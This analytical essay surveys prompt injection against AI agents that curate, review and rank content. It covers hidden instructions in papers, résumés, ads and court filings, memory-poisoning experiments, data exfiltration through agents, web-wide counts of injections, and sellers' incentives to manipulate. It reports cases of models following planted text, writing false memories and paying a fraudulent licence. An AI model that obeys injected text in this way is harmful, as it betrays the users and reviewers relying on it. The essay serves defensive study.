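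Keuper placed the added text directly in the input, so every model received it. In practice, a review system may drop part of a long paper. One of the systems in *Beyond Imitation* usually cut off the section containing the injected text, so the researchers had to supply it separately to complete the test.

### Conferences that hid instructions of their own

The organisers of ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference, declared it misconduct to hide text meant to obtain a favourable AI review (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Reviewers were not supposed to use language models, but the organisers said hiding such text was still wrong, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer is forbidden to take it. They explicitly allowed hidden text meant to detect AI use.

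A year later ICML used such text itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers put an invisible instruction in every submitted PDF for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A human then checked every match.

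The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. They removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewers responsible for those papers had broken the rule.

This is the best evidence in these cases that hidden text can work outside a laboratory. Hundreds of times, an assistant that the reviewer had chosen followed a hidden instruction, and the result appeared in the review the reviewer submitted. More reviewers probably used a model than were detected, since the method was public for most of the review period and anyone who rewrote the output could avoid detection.

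The 795 cases don't show that authors can get good reviews this way. Nobody knows how many reviewers uploaded a paper, so the success rate is unknown. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but including two harmless phrases is a much smaller request than changing a verdict.

NeurIPS 2026 also hid prompts in papers to catch AI-written peer reviews. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he rejected the first of his assigned papers because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers, but Auer suspects that others made the same mistake.

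### Job applications

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged about 1% for hidden text. More than 90% of that text contained no command. It was mostly lists of skills, along with invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, so under a strict definition most of it isn't prompt injection. The researchers suggest that applicants were targeting software that sorts a résumé into fields and matches keywords, on which a command would probably have no effect.

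The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the team chose not to test attacks on live systems. It is therefore unknown whether the hidden text got any of these applicants an interview.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank two pools of ten invented candidates for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a single résumé. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model how to judge, but claimed no new qualification. In one pool, all the candidates had five years of experience; in the other, half had five years and half had ten.

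Each cell in the table gives the average number of places gained, then the share of rounds in which the résumé rose at all.

| Model and candidate | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, equal candidates | 4.2 / 86% | 4.1 / 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, equal candidates | 0.6 / 7% | 2.4 / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced candidate | 3.0 / 41% | 6.5 / 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini, less experienced candidate | 0.0 / 7% | 2.6 / 46% |

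A résumé that starts at a random rank among ten can rise at most 4.5 places on average, so DeepSeek's response in the equal pool was close to the maximum. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, mostly ignored praise but not commands.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the effect on average, and that injection "can occasionally" lift a weaker candidate over a stronger one. That understates one of their results. When the model was DeepSeek and the injected text was a command, a less experienced candidate gained 6.5 places on average. The lowest possible starting place in the pool of ten was tenth, so the average final place was 3.5 or better, ahead of at least some of the five candidates with twice the experience.

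A ranking like this becomes a filter when the employer interviews only the top few. Moving from fourth to third may then get a candidate an interview that someone else would have had, while moving from ninth to sixth makes no difference. As more candidates in the equal pool injected text, the benefit shrank, and with DeepSeek it was close to zero once about eight in ten did.

The experiment used one job description and measured quality only by years of experience, so the size of the effect may differ in real hiring. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) ran a broader test of nine models as résumé screeners, in which some kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

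### A scam advertisement and two lawsuits

A fraudulent seller must get an advertisement past a platform's reviewer before earning anything from it. In a 2026 report, Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a page it had found in December 2025 that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text that told AI ad-review systems to approve the advertisement. One example the team examined contained 24 separate injection attempts.

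Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real attempt of its kind. It calls the case a "bypass" in one heading of its report, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed advertisement checker. The nearest measurement comes from a different task, labelling news articles. In tests by Yao and colleagues, a planted note changed most of GPT-6 Luna's labels, so a model that screens advertisements might well be vulnerable if it had no other protection.

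Courts have dealt with two attempts. In one, a Brazilian labour court found white text on a white background in a petition in May 2026. *AI Prompt Injections* (Mintz, 2026) reports that the court fined the two lawyers who had filed the petition for trying to manipulate its AI tools. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* (Ward, 2026) reports that the text asked for only a superficial challenge to the petition, and that the court caught it before it could affect the outcome. The other side normally challenges a petition, so the text would have suited the opposing lawyers' software at least as well as the court's.

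The American case involved Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against a medical group. His filing of 24 July 2026 contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI system to produce output that agreed with him. Someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page. Judge Walter Spader wrote that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, but he considered the attempt improper anyway. In a decision of 6 August he barred Elliott from filing electronically. Spader found no earlier American case, according to JetStream Security.

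Elliott told 404 Media that he had been auditing the court's systems (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). The journalists gave his motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. It produced one against him, and when they asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This single informal trial is the only reported test of whether the hidden text would have worked.

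In November 2025, Judge Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether a model that clerks use to summarise filings might sometimes process a different document from the one the judge reads. A judge who relied on the summary would be in the same position as the reader of Gibney's email.

### Keeping someone else's item out

The injected text in the manuscripts, the résumés, the scam page and Elliott's filing was meant to get those items let through. None of these cases shows an outsider using injected text to get a competitor's item hidden. The Brazilian petition comes closest, if its target was the opponent's reply.

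Laboratory results suggest that hostile text can make language models reject a paper. In Keuper's tests, it reduced acceptance to zero for five of ten models, and for four of those five it had a much larger effect than favourable text. But Keuper put the text in the paper under review, and a rival author normally can't edit someone else's manuscript.

A rival who controls only their own item can harm a competitor only if the model compares items. StakeBench, a shopping benchmark from June 2026, tested two web agents in 3,168 adversarial trials, and indirect injection succeeded in 42–68% of them. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in some failures a competing seller lost out while the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation. The seller could not see what had happened, and would not have learned of it from a complaint because the shopper had no reason to make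 one.

The scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that nobody tries this. People found the manuscripts and the court filings by examining openly submitted documents. To find a suppressed item, an investigator would need the filter's list of rejections, which outsiders rarely see.

Filters meant to catch injection can also suppress honest text when there is no attacker. Zhang and colleagues checked résumés flagged by their main detector and estimated that about one in seven was innocent. The usual causes were decorative text and fragments left by document software. A page that does contain injection commands may also be honest. Unit 42 reproduces many such commands in its report to warn readers, and asks AI agents in an opening note to treat the examples as educational. A filter that rejected every page containing such commands would hide the report from its intended readers.

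## Curating agents with memory, tools and personal data

If a filter wrongly lets in one advertisement, the woman's next digest can still be right, because the company's text is no longer in the model's input. But if her agent keeps notes about her between sessions, a hostile item can alter those notes and affect later digests. If the agent can also open pages and use her accounts, the item may get it to disclose information about her or act in her name.

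### How a line on a page becomes a preference

These agents usually store information about a user as ordinary prose. *MemRec* (2026) describes such memories as evolving narratives that summarise a user's preferences. *MemRerank* (2026) condenses a shopper's purchase history into preferences that the system can reuse in every later search. The notes about the woman might record that she cares more about buses than housing and wants nothing sponsored.

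Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process as two equations. When the user gives the assistant an input U, such as a request with a document attached, a writing process W may add something to the memory M:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session with a new input U′, a retrieval process R selects entries from the memory, and the model G produces its answer y with those entries in its input:

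y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Suppose the building company's article contains text that causes W to record that the woman considers the company's blog a reliable guide to planning news. The next day the article is no longer in the input, but R supplies the entry among the facts about the user. A model that has learned to treat web pages as untrustworthy may not treat the entry the same way.

The attack works only if the system writes the false entry, retrieves it later and then uses it:

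P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three steps separately on six models. For the first step, they used 500 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or preferred style of conversation. The table gives percentages for models that managed their own memory and later received requests on a topic related to the false entry.

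| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 |

Getting the entry written was hardest with Claude, but once the entry was in its input, Claude used it more often than the two GPT models did. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded on 41–74% of related requests and at most 1% of unrelated ones.

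An automated attacker had refined the text used in these tests. A simpler text, disguised as a user review, led the GPT models to write an entry at most 4.2% of the time and Claude never, but the other three models did so 62–79% of the time. GPT-5.5 also stored far fewer false entries when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant. All six models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced several of them.

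The low rate on unrelated requests is less reassuring for a curating agent than for a general assistant. The woman's agent handles much the same request every morning, on the same few topics. If it reads her whole profile each time it ranks, rather than retrieving parts of it, it always reads the false entry.

### How long a planted entry lasts

The memory software makes a large difference. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems, using an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers added hostile text to a single tool result, then had the agent carry out further office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a fresh session. With unrefined text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. With refined text, it did so in 9–46%.

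These agents began with an empty memory. In a harder test that mixed the four kinds of task, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, and the rate fell to 0–5%. Four of the five systems still stored the hostile text nearly every time, but it was now one of many entries that could be retrieved. Letta's rate, the highest in the first test, fell to zero. In Memora, the hostile text still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs, which would be enough for an attacker who needs only one purchase or one leaked file.

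A long-standing user may therefore be safer than a new one, at least where the software retrieves a few entries from a large store. A short profile that the ranker reads in full every time would offer less protection, because the ranker would always see the false entry.

Planted entries can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may copy the instruction into a saved record of what it did. In the first MemoryDojo test with refined text, such copies were present in 37–63% of the later sessions in which planted material resurfaced, so deleting the original entry might not be enough to remove the instruction.

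### DrunkAgent and recommenders whose items have memories

Some experimental recommenders give every product, as well as every user, its own agent with a memory. The product's agent revises its notes as it learns who likes the product. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Get the Agents Drunk*, attacked three versions of this design with a method called DrunkAgent, which alters only the description of the product that the attacker wants to promote. One part of the added text makes the product attractive to the ranker, and the other stops the product's agent from updating its notes, so that later experience doesn't overwrite the promotional text.

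The recommenders ranked ten products for each test user, drawn from Amazon data on CDs, office supplies or musical instruments. Before the attack, the attacker's chosen product came first in 1–5% of cases. Afterwards it came first in 13–49%, averaging about 25% across the nine combinations of recommender and product category. A random order would have put it first 10% of the time, so in the weakest results the attack raised an unpopular product only slightly above chance. The recommenders ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

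The woman couldn't detect this attack by checking her own profile, because the altered notes belong to the product. The same notes could affect anyone the system might recommend the product to.

Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *VirusCascade* that claims can also spread between users in this kind of system. They gave one artificial user a memory containing four rare phrases, let it take part in a single round of interactions and then removed it. In later rounds, the phrases appeared in the memories of about 30 of the 100 ordinary users. Roughly 80% of the memories that had picked up a phrase still contained one in each later round, compared with 2% in runs without the artificial user. The 2% figure is based on about two users per run, and the earlier figures on 18 to 30.

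The phrases persisted even though the system rewrites each user's short-term memory every round, so the model had to produce them again each time. In what Hao and colleagues call "reflection laundering", the system turns a planted claim into a plausible account of what the user likes, then builds on that account.

The researchers put phrases directly into a memory, which an outsider could not do. Their full attack instead used only a product description and a few fake accounts, and it placed the product in the top 20 for 38% of users on average, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. Attacks can also use images. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) subtly altered photographs stored in a shopping agent's memory, and about 85% of the agent's later recommendations in a mock shop matched the attacker's goal. That test also used older models.

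### Companies that asked to be remembered

Businesses have already tried to plant favourable entries about themselves in the memories of real assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy.

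Every company Microsoft identified was a real business, and one sold security products. Several offered health or financial advice, where a biased source could do more harm than it would in restaurant recommendations.

The report counts attempts but does not give the number of people who clicked or memories that changed. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its assistant, Copilot. The sample consisted of links in email, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

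Unlike the injections in the experiments, which reached the model as text on a web page, these prefilled prompts arrive as the user's own message. Training a model to give the user priority over web pages therefore doesn't help, and could make the model more likely to comply. The attack falls between direct and indirect injection because the user submits text that someone else wrote. Microsoft lists hidden text in pages and documents as another way to alter a memory, which doesn't require the user to click a prepared link.

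### Why a user may not notice

The delay between an injection and its effect is part of the problem. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud suppliers. By then he has forgotten the blog, and the assistant gives a detailed analysis with its recommendation.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a constraint, because the model could follow them while still seeming to do what the user had asked. If the woman's digest favours the building company's blog, she still gets planning news for her city. She never sees the digest she would have received without the false entry, so she can't compare the two. If the agent also learns from what she opens, her clicks on the company's articles may seem to confirm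 the preference.

Many assistants let users view and delete their stored memories, and Microsoft advises people to check them. Checking should catch a planted entry that names an unfamiliar company. It works less well when the entry is one believable line among hundreds, or when the software has merged it with things the user actually said.

### The profile as a target

Written profiles are a major argument for these agents because users can inspect and correct them. Lazar and colleagues compare instructing such an agent to training a new human assistant, because a direct instruction takes effect immediately and generalises, whereas a conventional feed needs months of scrolling to learn the same thing.

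An attacker who can write to the profile gets the same advantage, because one sentence about which sources the woman trusts could affect every article on planning.

The written profile is also worth stealing because anyone can read it, whereas a conventional recommender typically represents a user as a long list of numbers that mean little outside the system that produced them. The profile may cover the user's politics, her health worries and the subjects that make her angry. A thief could sell it or use it to write messages she would find persuasive. Lazar and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could act for a user while "armed with a detailed personal model", and argue that users need tighter control over these models as the models become more accurate.

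The woman can at least spot a false statement about herself if she reads the text, a protection that a list of numbers cannot give her.

### Which powers are dangerous together

A hostile page is harmless if the agent that reads it does nothing as a result. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows them sends the private data out through the external channel. Even loading a web image or giving the user a link to click can serve as that channel, because a web address can contain data.

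Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers demonstrated attacks of this type between 2023 and 2025. The makers promptly fixed nearly all of the vulnerabilities, usually by closing the channel through which the data left, but they could not stop the models from following the injected instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned the idea into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

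- it can process untrustworthy inputs (A);
- it can access sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it can change state or communicate externally (C).

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, because it includes actions that send nothing to the attacker, such as deleting a file or placing an order.

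Willison liked much of this, but in an addition to his *New prompt injection papers* (2025) he pointed out that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", although an attacker can do harm with those two alone. For example, an agent without private data could still post spam from an account it controls.

### Three curators compared

The table applies these ideas to three versions of the woman's agent.

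| Curator | Untrusted input | Private data | Can send or act | Likely worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer with no tools | Yes | Her request, perhaps her profile | No | Wrong scores |
| Reader with memory | Yes | Her profile | Only on its own memory | Lasting bias |
| Agent logged in to her accounts | Yes | Profile, messages, contacts | Yes | Disclosure or actions in her name |

The scorer meets both Willison's and Meta's conditions because it cannot send her profile anywhere and nothing persists after the call. But the building company can still get a high score for every article by putting the same text in each one. Meta says its rule does not cover "lower consequence" results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response. For a curator, a distorted response is the most direct harm, so a design can satisfy the rule and still give the woman a bad digest.

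For the second curator, much depends on whether writing to its own memory counts as changing state, which Meta's text does not cover. It probably should count for a curating agent, because one write can alter every later digest. The digest may also leak private data if it displays images from the web or links that the model has composed.

Memory also complicates a rule that applies within a single session. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads strangers' posts and updates its notes, with no access to her accounts. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads no posts but uses those notes and her email account to arrange a meeting. Tuesday's session appears to have no untrusted input, but the notes may contain a sentence from one of Monday's posts. A developer would have to treat the notes as untrusted too, unless the system had isolated the component that reads posts from the one that updates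 the notes. Existing defences were not designed around this delay, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that they cover memory poisoning incompletely.

The logged-in agent has all three powers, so a hostile post could try to make it follow accounts, message her friends or send out her profile. Willison reports a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, in which a web page led the Gemini model in Google's programming tool Antigravity to collect a user's credentials and send them out through a browser. The published evidence includes no comparable case involving a curating agent, but consumer products already combine the capabilities such an attack would need. Willison writes that OpenAI's browser Atlas can remember details of what a user has browsed and has an experimental mode in which ChatGPT operates web pages.

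An agent may be in this position without being logged in to anything. If it browses freely with the woman's profile in its input, it reads untrusted pages, holds private data and can send that data out in the next address it opens. The travel assistant in Meta's example avoids this by not visiting addresses it has constructed itself. The same restriction would still let the digest agent follow links returned by a trusted search service.

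Meta's other remedy, human approval, doesn't suit a curator well. The woman might check a message before it goes out, but she won't approve each of the 300 pages the agent opens before breakfast. Meta acknowledges that background processes like this are difficult to fit into its rule.

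## How common these attempts are and what drives content producers to them

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the largest count so far, found recognisable commands to AI readers on 9,676 of 1.2 billion web pages. At that rate, an agent that opened 300 random pages a day would meet one about every fourteen months. The true rate must be higher, because the search covered only certain kinds of wording. Agents also don't open pages at random, so how often they meet these commands may differ from this estimate.

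### Counting commands on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covered 24.8 million hosts, a host being roughly one website. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, built from published attacks and variations on them, and found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, often tutorials or articles about prompt injection. After manual checks, 12,075 instances on 285 hosts remained.

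The number of hosts is so much smaller because a site's operator can add one sentence to a template and have it appear on thousands of pages. Operators were responsible for about 81% of the instances. Another 18% came from people who had put job postings, marketplace listings or similar items on a platform, and 2% came from comments and other user posts. Those two smaller groups, 2,344 instances in all, most closely match the content producers a curating agent deals with.

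Many of the operators' instances were in HTTP headers, lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched only the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl. She found 7,959 sites that send headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 header injections, but these came from at most 179 hosts, which makes the gap between the two counts less surprising. They also treated every matching header as an injection without further checks.

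A week after publishing Andrews's scan, the security company Signals Corps released a scan of llms.txt files, which sites use to describe themselves to language models. Two of 113,457 sites had injection attempts in their files. Many site owners now write for AI readers, but very few use these channels to try to take control of the models.

It is harder to say whether the number is growing. Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots and reported in April 2026 that detections in its malicious category had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the increase could be a few detections or thousands. The category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files but not promotion, so it is a poor guide to what rankers face. Injections tend to stay up. Among Khodayari and colleagues' pages that the Internet Archive had also copied a year earlier, 66% already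 contained an injection in the earlier copy.

### What the text is for

To study the aims of these injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The table covers all 15,387 instances. One instance can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Instances | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
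| Disrupt the AI reader, mostly by asking for junk output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive. These categories seem to overlap, since at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both of the top two rows. Much of the junk is probably there to spoil the data of companies that scrape the site. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, more likely through shared software or a copied configuration than through separate decisions.

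Sites put text meant to expose bots in sign-up forms, forums and job applications. The text is usually an instruction for an AI reader to include some telltale item in its reply. ICML used a similar method with its reviewers.

The table has no separate row for pranks. Some are presumably among the junk and unclear cases, which include 1,463 instances on two hosts that asked for a story about one subject or another. Google has a category for harmless pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. It found many of them but does not give their share of the total. It also found site owners who wanted AI summaries to add useful context for readers, and one who tried to deter AI agents by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

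Of the aims behind these injections, promotion matters most to a curating agent, and a few sites account for much of it. A single host supplied 541 of the 1,521 promotional instances, all of them instructions to treat its pages as the authority on their subject. Another 502 instances, spread over 85 hosts, were requests for positive reviews. Only 48 promoted a job candidate.

The table has no row for fraud either, and the evidence for it is individual cases that security companies have picked out. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a site impersonating a well-known betting platform, with a footer that recommended it to AI readers as the only trusted source. Another site tried to make agents sign their users up for a paid plan. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Forcepoint found a page that contained a complete PayPal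 transaction and instructions for any agent that could make payments.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two more cases. In one, attackers used fake documentation for a programming package to tell agents they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. In the other, attackers imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid text on the fake site asking models to rank it first in searches for DeBank's login page. The second fraud depends on the ranking, because the top place brings in visitors who believe they have reached the real site.

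Nobody can estimate from such cases what share of attempts are fraud, because the companies reported them for being striking. Unit 42 rates its cases by severity, up to "critical" for an attempt to delete a database, but the rating reflects the attacker's goal and the harm the attack would do if it succeeded.

### Attempts and successes

These counts include attempts whether or not they succeeded. To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections from their collection. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%).

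Models complied in 3.9% of runs when they received only the plain text extracted from a page, and in 1.1% when they received the page's code, which reveals when text is hidden or in a comment. Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%. The rate was lowest, 0.2%, when models received the complete server response, but this is partly because a quarter of those runs failed, mostly when the input was too long. Curating agents often work from extracted text, as Saxton's did, so the plain-text figures are the relevant ones. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and then obeyed it.

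These rates are far below the ones SIREN reported, as expected. Most of the injected text on the web is a stock phrase that its author never tested against any model, whereas SIREN's attacker revised each edit up to 20 times. The low rates are therefore reassuring about current attempts but provide little evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. They also come from a test in which models summarised pages rather than ranked them.

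Zscaler tested its two cases on 26 models. When the agent had a payment tool with no spending limit, four models paid for the fake licence: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model accepted the imitation of DeBank when the real site was also in the input. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. A curator that compares a new site with a trusted source seems much less likely to be fooled than one that assesses each page alone.

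Zscaler's phrase "measurable real-world impact" overstates these results, which came from a sandbox test with no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none was for the small amount the page requested, so there is no sign that any agent in use paid. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media he suspected the prices were low to stay within the spending limits people set for their agents.

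### What the searches could not find

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, so it contains very little social media and no email. The surveys therefore largely miss the places where many curating agents would work. Google has seen injections on social media but is keeping them for a separate study. Microsoft looked at email traffic and found the 31 companies that put requests to be remembered into links. A site can also serve an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and send Common Crawl's crawler a clean page.

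A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text inside images and, most importantly, text that makes claims instead of giving instructions. In 99% of the instances Khodayari and colleagues found, the text tried to replace the model's task. They conclude that people who write injections favor direct replacement over subtle persuasion, and they advise defenders to look for direct replacement first. But they had searched for phrases that replace a model's instructions, so they were unlikely to find much else. In their limitations section, they say more carefully that the results describe explicit injections and set a lower bound.

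A search for known injection phrases would have missed nearly all the hidden text in the résumés Zhang and colleagues studied, because over 90% of it contained no command. Hidden text was more than a thousand times as common in those résumés as injections were on web pages. The building company's list of the city's best places to live would be even harder to find because it is visible and looks like any other list, and nobody has counted such pages.

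### Two sellers and one place

Sellers who want a language model to recommend them compete with one another, which gives even reluctant sellers a reason to manipulate the model. Site owners who want to keep scrapers away don't face this competition.

Suppose the woman's digest has room for one article about new housing each day, and the building company and a rival both want the spot, which is worth 10 to either of them. If both write honestly, each gets the spot half the time. If only one manipulates the ranker, it gets the spot nine times in ten, but manipulating costs 1. The first number in each cell is the company's average daily payoff, and the second is the rival's.

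| | Rival writes honestly | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Company writes honestly | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| Company manipulates | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If the rival is honest, the company gets 8 by manipulating and 5 by not. If the rival manipulates, the company gets 4 by manipulating and 1 by not. The company does better by manipulating in either case, and so does the rival, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 5 if both had been honest. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which individual incentives leave everyone worse off.

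More generally, let v be the value of the place, g the extra share that a lone manipulator wins, and c the cost. Manipulating pays, whatever the other seller does, when

vg > c

Here the inequality is 4 > 1. For a seller who only has to add a few sentences to a page, c is close to zero, so even a small, unreliable effect would be worth having.

The woman also loses, although the table doesn't include her. Suppose each seller has the better article half the time, and an undisturbed ranker picks the better one on 80% of days. A ranker that responds only to manipulation picks it on 50%. She might avoid this loss if the two manipulations cancelled exactly and the ranker judged the articles on their merits, but it would be rash to count on that.

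Nestaas and colleagues tested the idea on 2024 search assistants. They asked for a recommendation among four competing products and varied how many of the four carried an attack. The table shows how much the assistant's recommendation rate for a seller's product changed when that seller also used an attack. A change of 1.00 would mean the product went from never being recommended to always being recommended.

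| Rivals already attacking | Bing Copilot | Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 1 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| 2 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −0.99 |

The researchers conclude that a seller has reason to attack no matter how many others already do, since attacking raises its recommendation rate relative to its competitors', and that all sellers do worse than if everyone had held back. The collective loss is clear, but the individual incentive is much less consistent than in the two-seller game, as only three of the eight changes are gains. The first attacker gained nothing in absolute terms, probably because the assistants were already recommending nearly everything, so the benefit came from pushing the others down. The last honest seller lost almost all its recommendations by joining, because Claude often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several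 attacks.

That refusal changes sellers' incentives, because a seller can no longer assume that copying its rivals is the safe choice. But it also leaves a user who asked for a camera recommendation without an answer.

Later studies, including Baxi and colleagues' résumé test, also found that the advantage fades as others copy the technique. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of rewriting pages, without inserting commands, so that conversational search engines would favour them. Most of the methods did little or nothing, and the overall gains shrank as more producers adopted them. These results give producers a reason not to use such methods, but some may still be persuaded by optimisation firms, which profit from selling them whether or not they work.

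Sellers also meet more than once, which could in principle help. Suppose each stays honest until the other manipulates, and from then on both manipulate every day. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's payoff relative to today's. A seller tempted to cheat would gain vg − c today and then lose c on every later day, so honesty holds if

δ ≥ 1 − c/(vg)

With the numbers above, δ must be at least 0.75. As c falls towards zero, the threshold rises to 1 and the arrangement fails, because a future in which everybody manipulates for free is no worse for the sellers than one in which nobody does, although the reader would still prefer that nobody did.

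Hu's *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses a fuller version of this repeated game and also finds that restraint is easier to sustain among players who care about the future. It shows that lowering the success rate of attacks can, under some conditions, make attacking more attractive, probably because a defence that weakens attacks also weakens the retaliation that had deterred sellers from attacking.

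### What changed the payoff for web spam

Site owners once used similar tricks on search engines. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) points out that 25 years ago they used white text on a white background to rise in search results. Early engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so site owners added popular search terms that visitors couldn't see. Engines came to rely more on other evidence, such as links from other sites, which made g smaller. They also began to punish sites they caught. In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for showing keyword-filled pages to the search engine but not to visitors. Google restored the site a few days later, after BMW had taken the pages down.

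If d is the chance of being caught and L the loss that follows, manipulating pays only when

vg > c + dL

In the example, dL has to exceed 3. If the company expected to be caught on one day in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 300, or 60 days of honest income. Disappearing from a major search engine for a few months could easily cost that much.

Some current rules threaten the same penalties for text aimed at AI readers. By 2025, Microsoft's Bing guidelines for websites listed prompt injection against its language models as an abuse that could get a site demoted or removed. Google's spam policies prohibit hiding text to manipulate its search engine, no matter who or what the text addresses, and violators can be ranked lower or removed from the results. Google also told site owners in its 2025 guidance on AI features that they needed no special files or markup to appear in those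 features. In peer review, ICML similarly prohibits hidden text in manuscripts.

Hidden commands are a fairly good target for such rules. About 87% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to visitors, and a search engine that holds both a page's code and the displayed page can look for them by comparing the two. The threat works best on a well-known company with a long-established site. L is close to zero for the people behind the fake DeBank page, because they can quickly register another address.

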